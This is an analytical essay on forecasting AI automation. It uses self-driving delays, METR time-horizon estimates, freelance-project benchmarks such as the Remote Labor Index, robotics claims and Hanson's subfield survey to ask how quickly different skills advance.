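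*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* assumes that at least one essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate, so people remain necessary even with unlimited compute. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on that assumption. Driving and plumbing may be very expensive to automate, but people do both with ordinary bodies and brains, so it's hard to see why the cost of automating them should be infinite.

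A missing skill limits harm much less than it limits production. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains in growth require machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but that someone can do great damage by breaking just one. In his example, a criminal could attack the financial system using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, an attack that wouldn't require the AI to know how to drive.

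## Why driving took so long, and which causes apply to other skills

Driving is the best-known example of a skill that seemed almost automated and then took far longer than people expected. If the causes of that delay are common, many other skills will probably be slow to automate too, and a general AI that needs all of them will be delayed. The delay is much weaker evidence about software, science or office work if its causes are specific to cars.

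### From the first demonstrations to paying passengers

A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, mentioned that truck first when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy also remembered a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, in "2014 or something like that". The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026).

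Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left the other four open. The early forecasters allowed plenty of time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1965 that it would take 20 years. Most predictions made after 2010 allowed five years or less, and eight of them came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who made one nearly every year from 2015 to 2023.

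The table isn't a fair sample of opinion, because many of the forecasters were selling cars or raising money. Paul Christiano (2023) recalls that in 2016 most people he asked doubted that driverless taxis would reach ten American cities by 2023. Three of them worked on self-driving cars and thought even a 50% chance was crazy. The grades also assume that the forecasters meant cars that were widespread or on sale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that some predictions might pass if small taxi services count. For example, a Waymo director's 2014 forecast of 2017 to 2020 looks fairly good if the Phoenix taxis count.

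By 2022 many investors had given up. Uber and Lyft had left the field, Argo AI had closed, and the value of self-driving start-ups had fallen by 81% in two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this seriously because they thought nobody was better placed to judge the technology than the companies and their backers. Investors had recently valued Waymo at $30 billion. In February 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. So the pessimism of 2022 was also a poor guide, at least for Waymo, the leading company.

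### Where driverless services stand in late 2026

In February 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six cities (Claims Journal, 2026). By March it was giving 500,000, twice as many as the previous April (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Brooks had expected ten by the end of the year, though he was counting only America's 100 biggest cities.

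State data for California show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Karpathy said in 2025 that the service didn't yet pay for itself, and empty miles add costs without bringing in fares.

Several comparisons with human drivers strongly favour Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one that Waymo's own researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another, based on insurance claims. IIHS made its own, and Waymo keeps a running comparison on its website.

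| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers, as summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer crashes reported to police |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report |
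| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The IIHS study is the most useful check because it was done by researchers outside Waymo. They read reports of 736 crashes from all the companies and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The insurance comparison gave nearly the same result against recent models with modern driver-assistance systems, so the newness of Waymo's cars doesn't explain its advantage.

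These figures cover only the driving Waymo has chosen to do. Its cars keep to roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the human benchmarks on its website exclude freeways. Waymo is also the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its rivals' crash rates.

Injury statistics also leave out many kinds of bad driving. Waymo began giving driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day another tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately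 slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101, so injury statistics would not include the incident. Over the previous year its cars had also passed stopped school buses and driven into flooded streets.

Waymo's rivals are smaller. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, and federal regulators opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were charging for driverless rides in parts of several cities by 2025. Aurora, which Urmson was running when Brooks wrote about him, plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

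Driverless taxis are still at Level 4, with remote staff to help them. Karpathy told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he said he didn't know how Waymo's system works. He won't consider self-driving finished until people no longer need a driving licence. That is a long way off, since people in the four areas drove about 222 billion miles during the years that IIHS studied, while Waymo drove 50 million.

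### Why one perfect ride proved so little

Karpathy calls the work that follows a good demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine. At 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. Each nine means cutting failures by a factor of ten, and he says each takes about the same amount of work.

Suppose the car he rode in around 2014 would have crashed once every 100 miles without help. It would still have needed no help on about nine in ten ten-mile rides. *TeraSim* (2025) gives the average human driver's crash rate as 1.86 per million miles, or about one every 540,000 miles. A car could therefore impress nearly every passenger and still crash more than 5,000 times as often as a human driver.

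Closing a gap of that size takes between three and four nines. Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three during his five years there. At that pace, the 2014 car would have closed the gap roughly six to nine years later, about when Waymo opened in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The match may be luck, since the starting figure is invented and the pace is another company's, but it shows how a car can give a perfect ride and still be years from ready.

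*TeraSim* also reports a test of the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The software received the exact positions of everything around it and the state of the traffic lights, so it couldn't fail by misreading a camera image. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average driver. Autoware isn't commercial taxi software, but the test shows that software can be good enough to drive through ordinary traffic and still need three more nines of reliability.

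Each nine can take as much work as the last because of the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. Suppose 100 common situations cause 90% of a car's failures, 100 rarer ones cause 9%, and 100 still rarer ones cause 0.9%. Engineers who fix the first 100 cut failures by 90% and gain one nine. To gain the next, they have to fix another 100, although each of those fixes prevents only a tenth as many failures.

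The rare situations are also harder to find. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it encounters a situation that occurs once every 500,000 miles about eight times a week, and one that occurs once every 100 million miles about twice a year. A company with only a hundred cars might not encounter the rarer one for decades.

That each nine takes equal work is a rule of thumb, though, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained. If the second group held 200 situations and the third 400, each nine would take twice as much work as the one before. But the next nine might take little work if a better learning method dealt with a whole group at once.

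The number of nines a car needs depends on which failures people count. According to Waymo's website, human drivers on the streets where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. (This is higher than *TeraSim*'s rate for all crashes, partly because it covers city streets and allows for unreported crashes.) Human drivers have a crash involving serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles and one serious crash every 100 million.

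Showing that a car has reached such a standard takes a lot of driving. A system as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 14 million miles without a serious crash, so a developer needs roughly that many miles without one to be fairly confident that its system is safer. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take almost four years to cover that distance, while Waymo's present fleet would take less than a month.

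### How many nines other work needs

Driving needs so many nines of reliability because a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Christiano thinks people who expect reliability to hold back AI everywhere are relying too heavily on this one example. He points out that driving depends on vigilance more than most human jobs do. Most minutes are easy, and the driver's most important task is to handle the rare dangerous ones correctly. A software engineer doesn't have to make a long series of snap judgements, and can write tests and think carefully about the code. Christiano adds that when exceptional moments matter in software, they more often offer an opportunity than require someone to avoid a mistake.

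Checking an AI system's work before it is used can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the system makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its changes to a program, and tests and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes. Then only one change in 2,000 does any harm, a twentyfold improvement without any change to the AI itself. This kind of review isn't possible for a left turn in traffic, because the car has to act before anyone could check its decision.

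Karpathy agrees that mistakes are tolerable in some programming, such as a hobby project built by asking an AI for code. He thinks software that companies deploy is more like driving, because one mistake could create a security hole and expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. In his view, the damage from bad software is "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash affects the people nearby.

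Patel objected that human drivers make a mistake only about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding system held to such a standard would be much harder to release. (These figures are inconsistent, because they imply driving 57,000 miles a year.) But he also saw that an AI that writes code all day would get through seven years of human work much faster. The same error rate can be acceptable at one speed but not at another. In the example above, a programmer who makes five changes a day would cause harm about once in 400 working days, while a group of AI systems making 1,000 changes a day would cause it every other day.

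Christiano and Karpathy disagree less than they first appear to. Christiano says the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. Karpathy makes an exception for work in which failure has minor consequences. They differ on how much important software resembles driving, which depends largely on whether checks catch the mistakes that matter. A test finds only the kinds of error it covers, and serious security holes are often ones that nobody thought of. Tests may therefore remove most common mistakes but miss many of the rare ones that make up the long tail.

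Christiano is probably right about most office work, because a person usually reads a draft letter or a budget before anyone acts on it. Karpathy's warning applies to a smaller set of tasks, such as sending a large payment or updating the software in a pacemaker. Science includes both kinds of task. A chemist expects most attempts at a new compound to fail, and each failure wastes only an afternoon, but even a few failures in handling a dangerous virus could do serious harm.

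A few dangerous tasks could still set the date of a general AI that requires every skill, even though most work tolerates errors.

### Slow and expensive feedback

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also blame slow feedback. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second, whereas by 2023 Waymo had spent 14 years collecting experience on real roads, including its years as a Google project.

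Engineers have very few examples of the most important failures to learn from. At its current crash rate, Waymo's whole fleet has fewer than three injury crashes a week. Engineers can also study near misses and sudden braking, and they can run simulations. But simulated pedestrians are useful only if they behave like real ones, and a test like the one in *TeraSim* can't reveal errors in what a car detects, because it gives the software perfect information about its surroundings.

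This cause applies to many other kinds of work, but to varying degrees. A programmer can run a set of tests in seconds, and software can check a formal mathematical proof almost as quickly, so these tasks are more like chess. It is much harder to find out whether a program will still be easy to change in three years. Experimental science can be worse than driving. Self-driving developers can collect data faster by putting more cars on the road, but a drug trial may take years to produce a single result and can't be sped up that way. Managers may wait a year to learn whether they hired the right person, and they never learn how the candidates they rejected would have done.

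Slow feedback is therefore a better reason than serious failures to expect delays in automating ordinary professional work. Slow feedback matters less if a system already knows most of what the job requires and has to learn only the last part from experience, as a teenager does when learning to drive.

### Computing power in the car

A car has to respond to a child in the road within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits inside the car and runs on its battery. A language model in a data centre can spend minutes on a question and use far more power. Developers can often improve a neural network by making it bigger, but the limits on time, space and power in a car restrict how big it can be.

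A commenter on Christiano's post estimated how much of a Tesla's battery a bigger network would use. The car's chip used about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that used ten times as much power would take about 6% of the battery and add thousands of dollars to the price. One that used a hundred times as much would take about two-thirds of the battery, so the car could accommodate a tenfold increase but not a hundredfold one. The commenter guessed that a tenfold increase might bring "an extra 9 or two of reliability".

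Nobody outside the companies knows how much this limit slowed them down. Whatever part of the delay it caused is weak evidence about work at a desk. Karpathy accepts most of this, but adds that AI systems doing office work on a large scale will also need to respond reasonably fast, because companies will have to serve an enormous number of them. A company can solve that problem by buying more computers. Robots are more like cars, because a robot catching a falling plate can't wait long for an answer from a data centre.

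### Regulators and new cities

Waymo expands one area at a time. In one week in October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles in five places (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). According to Briefly, the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there in a few months, but it takes much longer where the city or state has no rules for driverless taxis.

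Rules like these slow the spread of driverless cars, but they are a weak explanation for the missed predictions. Companies were already testing cars on California's roads in 2014. Christiano wrote in 2023 that regulation had matured enough to allow driverless services, and that these services would spread significantly faster if the technology were better. Some regulation also prolongs delays that unreliable driving began. California imposed the freeway ban after Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, even though the company had tried to fix the problem in May.

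Software can spread much faster than driverless taxis, because serving another user of a language model takes only some time on an existing computer rather than another car. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He still expects law, insurance and public opinion to slow AI down in other fields, and he wondered what the equivalent would be of people putting a cone on a Waymo. Medicine is an obvious candidate for such delays, because doctors need a licence to practise.

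Patel suggested, more hopefully, that taking a general AI model into a new kind of work might be like taking a working driverless taxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Patel's reason was that much of the work on driving went into reliable perception and enough common sense to understand, for example, a person waving traffic down another road. General AI models now have a good deal of both.

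Waymo's expansion partly supports Patel. It opened in four cities between 2020 and 2024, then went from six to 15 between February and November 2026. Freeways are a counterexample, because Waymo's cars still couldn't cope reliably with roadworks on the freeway near San Francisco after years of driving around the city. The new cities mostly had the kinds of streets the cars had already driven on, whereas the freeways involved unfamiliar situations. Patel's comparison works for jobs that resemble what AI already does well, but much less well for other jobs.

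Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, and said he didn't know how much general models really provide without extra work. He also said software engineering might be much harder than driving, because driving is "just one of thousands of things that people do". A little later he seemed to suggest the opposite, saying that a special-purpose system may in a sense be harder to build because its skill doesn't come from more general training.

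Both can be true if general training provides only the first one or two nines of reliability in each skill. A single model could then become fairly good at thousands of tasks at once, as language models have. But if the remaining nines depend on rare situations that differ from task to task, developers would still have to work through those situations separately for every task that needs the extra reliability.

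## How fast different skills have advanced

Driving took much longer than its developers promised, but other skills may have advanced just as slowly. Comparing them fairly requires a common scale, because a car's miles between crashes and a chatbot's algebra scores aren't directly comparable. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works, and the model is usually several times faster than the person.

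METR first used this scale for software and research tasks, on which the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the scale to nine existing benchmarks (sets of test tasks with published scores), covering subjects such as mathematics contests, science questions, office software and Tesla's driving system.

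### From test scores to time horizons

For most of the benchmarks, METR assumed that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer for people:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))**

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how strongly length predicts difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour ones. For multiple-choice questions, METR adds an allowance for lucky guesses.

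The original study had a result for every model on every task. Most public benchmarks give only an overall score, so METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. If every task on a test takes people ten minutes and a model solves 77% of them, its estimated horizon is 40 minutes, even though nobody tested it on a 40-minute task. If β were 1.2, the estimate would be only 20 minutes.

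The human times are often rough too. For one set of mathematics problems, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions without a calculator and got 24 right. For a set of programming puzzles, he estimated the times from his memory of practising similar ones for job interviews.

The method also fails when a task's length has little to do with its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments of it. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison.

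### Fast and slow skills in 2025

On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

Horizons for using a computer by sight, as an office worker does, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Some of the weakness was in controlling the mouse. The paper "OSWorld", which introduced one of these benchmarks, had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, even though the models often planned the steps correctly.

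The horizon of Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in five years, compared with about 33,000-fold if it doubles every four months. None of the skills METR examined, including driving, had clearly stopped improving or fallen below an exponential trend.

### Where the Tesla figure comes from

METR couldn't use the logistic method for driving, because nobody gives cars a set of short and long trips to pass or fail. Instead, it used reports from Tesla owners, which the website Tesla FSD Tracker collected from surveys and two tracking apps. The reports show how far the cars travel between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving and the person takes over.

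METR left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It then converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. An average of 100 miles between disengagements, 50 in the city and 50 on highways, becomes 150 minutes of driving.

The last step converts this average into a 50% horizon. If the chance of a disengagement is the same in every minute, and a car averages *k* minutes between disengagements, its probability of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That probability is one half when *t* is *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, so the car in the example has a horizon of about 104 minutes.

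The arithmetic is correct, but the reports are weak evidence. Owners choose when to use the system and may switch it on only where they expect it to work. Some also take over because they are nervous, when the car would have been fine. If owners try the software on harder roads as it improves, the figures will understate its progress.

METR saw a bigger problem in relying on Tesla's data, because Waymo was probably far ahead. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't tell what the claim meant and had no usable data from the company. The 20-month figure therefore describes Tesla's product, not the best driving that machines could do.

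The length of a driving horizon also means little without a definition of failure. Waymo has one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. If only those crashes counted as failures, the same conversion at city speed would give it a horizon of about four years of non-stop driving. That isn't a serious estimate, because it ignores the remote staff and every mistake that hurts nobody.

The rate of improvement is easier to interpret, and it doesn't match Karpathy's account very well. Each added nine of reliability requires a tenfold increase in the time between failures. That is a little over three doublings, which take about five and a half years at Tesla's rate. Karpathy roughly estimated two or three nines in five years. He may have been thinking of a different kind of failure, or driving may have advanced faster than METR's figure suggests.

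A slow doubling time matters more in driving than elsewhere because a car that completes only half its drives without a disengagement is far from reliable enough. If the failure rate is constant, a car with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of about 1.7 minutes, which is the longest drive it would complete without a disengagement 99 times out of 100. Raising the 99% horizon to two hours would take about six more doublings, or ten years at Tesla's rate. In software, going from 50% to 99% would take nearly eight doublings if the logistic curve holds that far, but only about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

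Nobody has measured the 99% horizon directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

### Computer use in late 2026

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its software chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It still relies on the 2025 study for other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

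AI systems have become much better at using computers. Epoch AI earlier reported that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, which took them a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems completed a little over 40%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark's successor, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, up from 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model. So misplaced mouse clicks, which spoiled many early attempts, are now a much smaller problem.

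The 40% and the 72.6% aren't directly comparable, though, because OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, OpenAI used only the ones that work without the internet, and models received partial credit for unfinished work. The newer tasks also seem much longer, as Astra needed about 40 minutes for each in OpenAI's simulations. If METR's trend continued, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. OpenAI's results are compatible with that, but confirming it would require human times for the same tasks.

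Astra did worse on tests closer to office work. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where its predecessor scored 18.1%. These figures come from OpenAI, which makes Astra.

Different skills can improve by very different amounts from one model to the next. On a test of reading printed music for string quartets, where 1 is a perfect score, OpenAI's models went from 0.19 to 0.84 in one release. The same release raised the score on DeepSWE, a programming test, from 72.7% to 74.1%.

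A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found a much smoother pattern. It used over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations. The researchers found little evidence of sudden jumps in a few tasks (crashing waves) and concluded that progress was mostly broad and continuous (rising tides).

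Both patterns can be real, since a few skills may jump while the average of thousands rises steadily. Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. Their result makes it more likely that the skills for such tasks arrive close together, which reduces the delay from needing many of them, but it gives no reason to expect driving or plumbing to advance as quickly.

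### Paid projects from start to finish

Most benchmarks test one fairly small piece of work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, selected from 550 gathered from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI system gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time.

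At first, the best system successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects, and the failures were often basic. Nearly half of the failures involved poor-quality work, including drawings and models that looked as if a child had made them, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. In some projects, a house changed shape from one view to the next.

By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, as the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This trend can't last long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

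Better models account for only part of the increase. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. In the July tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models had $50, and Fable 5 had $150 because it cost more to run. The testers also added a second AI agent that checked the first one's work and sent it back for changes, which improved the results. The higher score is still a fair measure of what people can now automate, because a customer could use the same budget and add a second agent too.

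One of the July projects asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. An evaluator had to inspect the model in the proper software to notice this.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this sort of checking and found that it did it badly. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated how good the newest ones were.

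The projects also give reason to doubt that length is a good general measure of difficulty. Models were no more likely to fail a project that had taken a person days than one that had taken an hour. They could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for these projects. METR's scale works well for programming, but a single time horizon for "office work" would hide most of the important differences between tasks.

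Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do every remote job, because the index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects whose results take months to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar benchmarks. It concludes that progress on them should track real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that a profession can be automated from end to end. For example, a freelancer with a clear brief doesn't have to work out what the client really wants or remember what the last client complained about.

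Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with demanding work, but even Fable 5.2, which leads the freelance ranking, was not good enough to replace a colleague there.

### Robots

Physical skills other than driving are much harder to place on this scale. METR collected scores from RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, but had no data on how long the tasks take humans, so it used the length of the demonstrations instead.

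A newer claim bears more directly on whether broad training helps with physical work. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced substantial progress on robotics tests. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's details in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A video shows the model controlling robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture of a robot. Anthropic says the model has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a public benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, it did better than the other general models tested in the same way and most of the AI systems built specifically for robots.

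If that result holds up, it is some of the best evidence so far that training on text and images helps with physical skills. In the earlier cost model, it would mean *s*, the share of the work that transfer saves, is well above zero for at least some manual tasks. A general model that beats most specialised ones also counts against the view that each physical skill will need its own engineering project.

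But the claim comes from the company that sells the model, and a model with no explicit training on a task may still have had other training on robots. The result also doesn't show how much of the skill came from text, images or practice at something similar. To separate them, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without one type of training data, as Aryabumi and colleagues did with code.

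The video is weaker evidence than the benchmark because it doesn't show how often the robots fail. Even twenty successes in a row would leave a lot of doubt about the failure rate. A robot that fails one time in seven, often enough to drop a plate or two every time it empties a dishwasher, has about a 5% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row.

A simulated robot with two arms doesn't have to walk, and its objects behave as the simulator's designers decided. In Wozniak's coffee test, a robot would have to find the cups, open a drawer that sticks and avoid the cat, in a room nobody has arranged for its cameras. Solving a puzzle cube is weak evidence that a robot could do any of that. The useful measure for grasping, housework and walking is the success rate over many attempts in homes the developers have never seen, and neither the video nor RoboDojo provides one.

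### What the order of progress shows

AI has advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in driving, even though their problems are more varied. Repairing a payment system and writing a weather app, for example, have less in common than two taxi rides. Breadth alone therefore doesn't determine which skills advance first.

Games make a cleaner comparison because chess, Go and poker are about equally narrow. METR notes that machines became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Something other than breadth therefore caused these gaps of up to two decades. For Go, METR points to the huge number of possible positions.

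Breadth seems to matter more within a single job. The bathroom project required a system to read an old plan, build a model, furnish it, make pictures and keep all the files consistent. A system that was quite good at each step could still produce something no client would accept. This helps explain why models with software horizons of over an hour completed only 2.5% of freelance projects in 2025, and it fits Hanson's view that combining tools is much of the work.

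How researchers choose what to measure also weakens the comparison with driving. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score. When tasks are easy to score, it is also easy to train a model on similar ones by rewarding it for each correct answer. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training better than driving does. People may also create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slow fields. When METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, the models did substantially worse.

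*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells expert work to AI developers, matches 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 work tasks in the US government's catalogue and finds that they cover 924, or about 5%. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The count leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered and, as usual, depends on how work is divided into tasks, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by the counting method.

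So easy scoring may explain much of the fast progress in programming. If so, the order in which skills advance depends on feedback rather than breadth, and a varied skill with quick, reliable feedback can come before a narrow one without it. But scores on the freelance projects rose sixteenfold in about a year even though people have to judge every project, which suggests that easy scoring isn't essential to fast progress either.

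The pace of the slowest required skills matters more than the average pace for predicting when general AI will arrive. METR says the date of broad automation will probably depend on the last skills that machines master. Its study included very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such skills usually catch up or stay behind.

A skill that starts 50 times behind the leaders but doubles every four months, as they do, reaches each level about two years after them. One that starts level with them but doubles every 20 months falls 50 times behind in a little over two years, and the gap keeps growing. Computer use looks like the first kind, and driving, at least in Tesla's version, looked like the second. Nobody knows which kind nursing is. METR points out that nursing and management are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks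 in its study test hardly any of the skills that either one needs.

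## Forecasts built on counting skills

Nobody knows which slow skills will catch up, but people have still predicted when general AI will arrive. Most of them had to draw conclusions about the whole from parts such as subfields of AI, steps towards a goal, occupations or items on a test.

### Hanson's survey of subfields

Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, attended a conference for specialists in probability and AI in 2012. The most impressive demonstration was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% picked out something important. Hanson was impressed because he knew how hard the problem was, but he guessed that his part of the field had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up.

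Hanson kept adding other people's answers to *AI Progress Estimate* until 2017. When he met someone with long experience in an area of AI, he asked how far the area had come in twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human level. He wanted them to judge the area as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define an area that has done well.

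If a subfield covers a share *p* of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, then

**years still to go = 20 / p − 20**

An answer of 10% gives 180 years, and 5% gives 380. The table applies this calculation to some of the roughly 15 answers, as listed in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts.

| Subfield and year of the answer | Share covered in 20 years | Human level, at the same pace |
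|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, 2013 | past human level 20 years before | already reached |
| Natural language processing, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotics, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Robotic grasping, 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |
| Explanations people can understand, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5997 |

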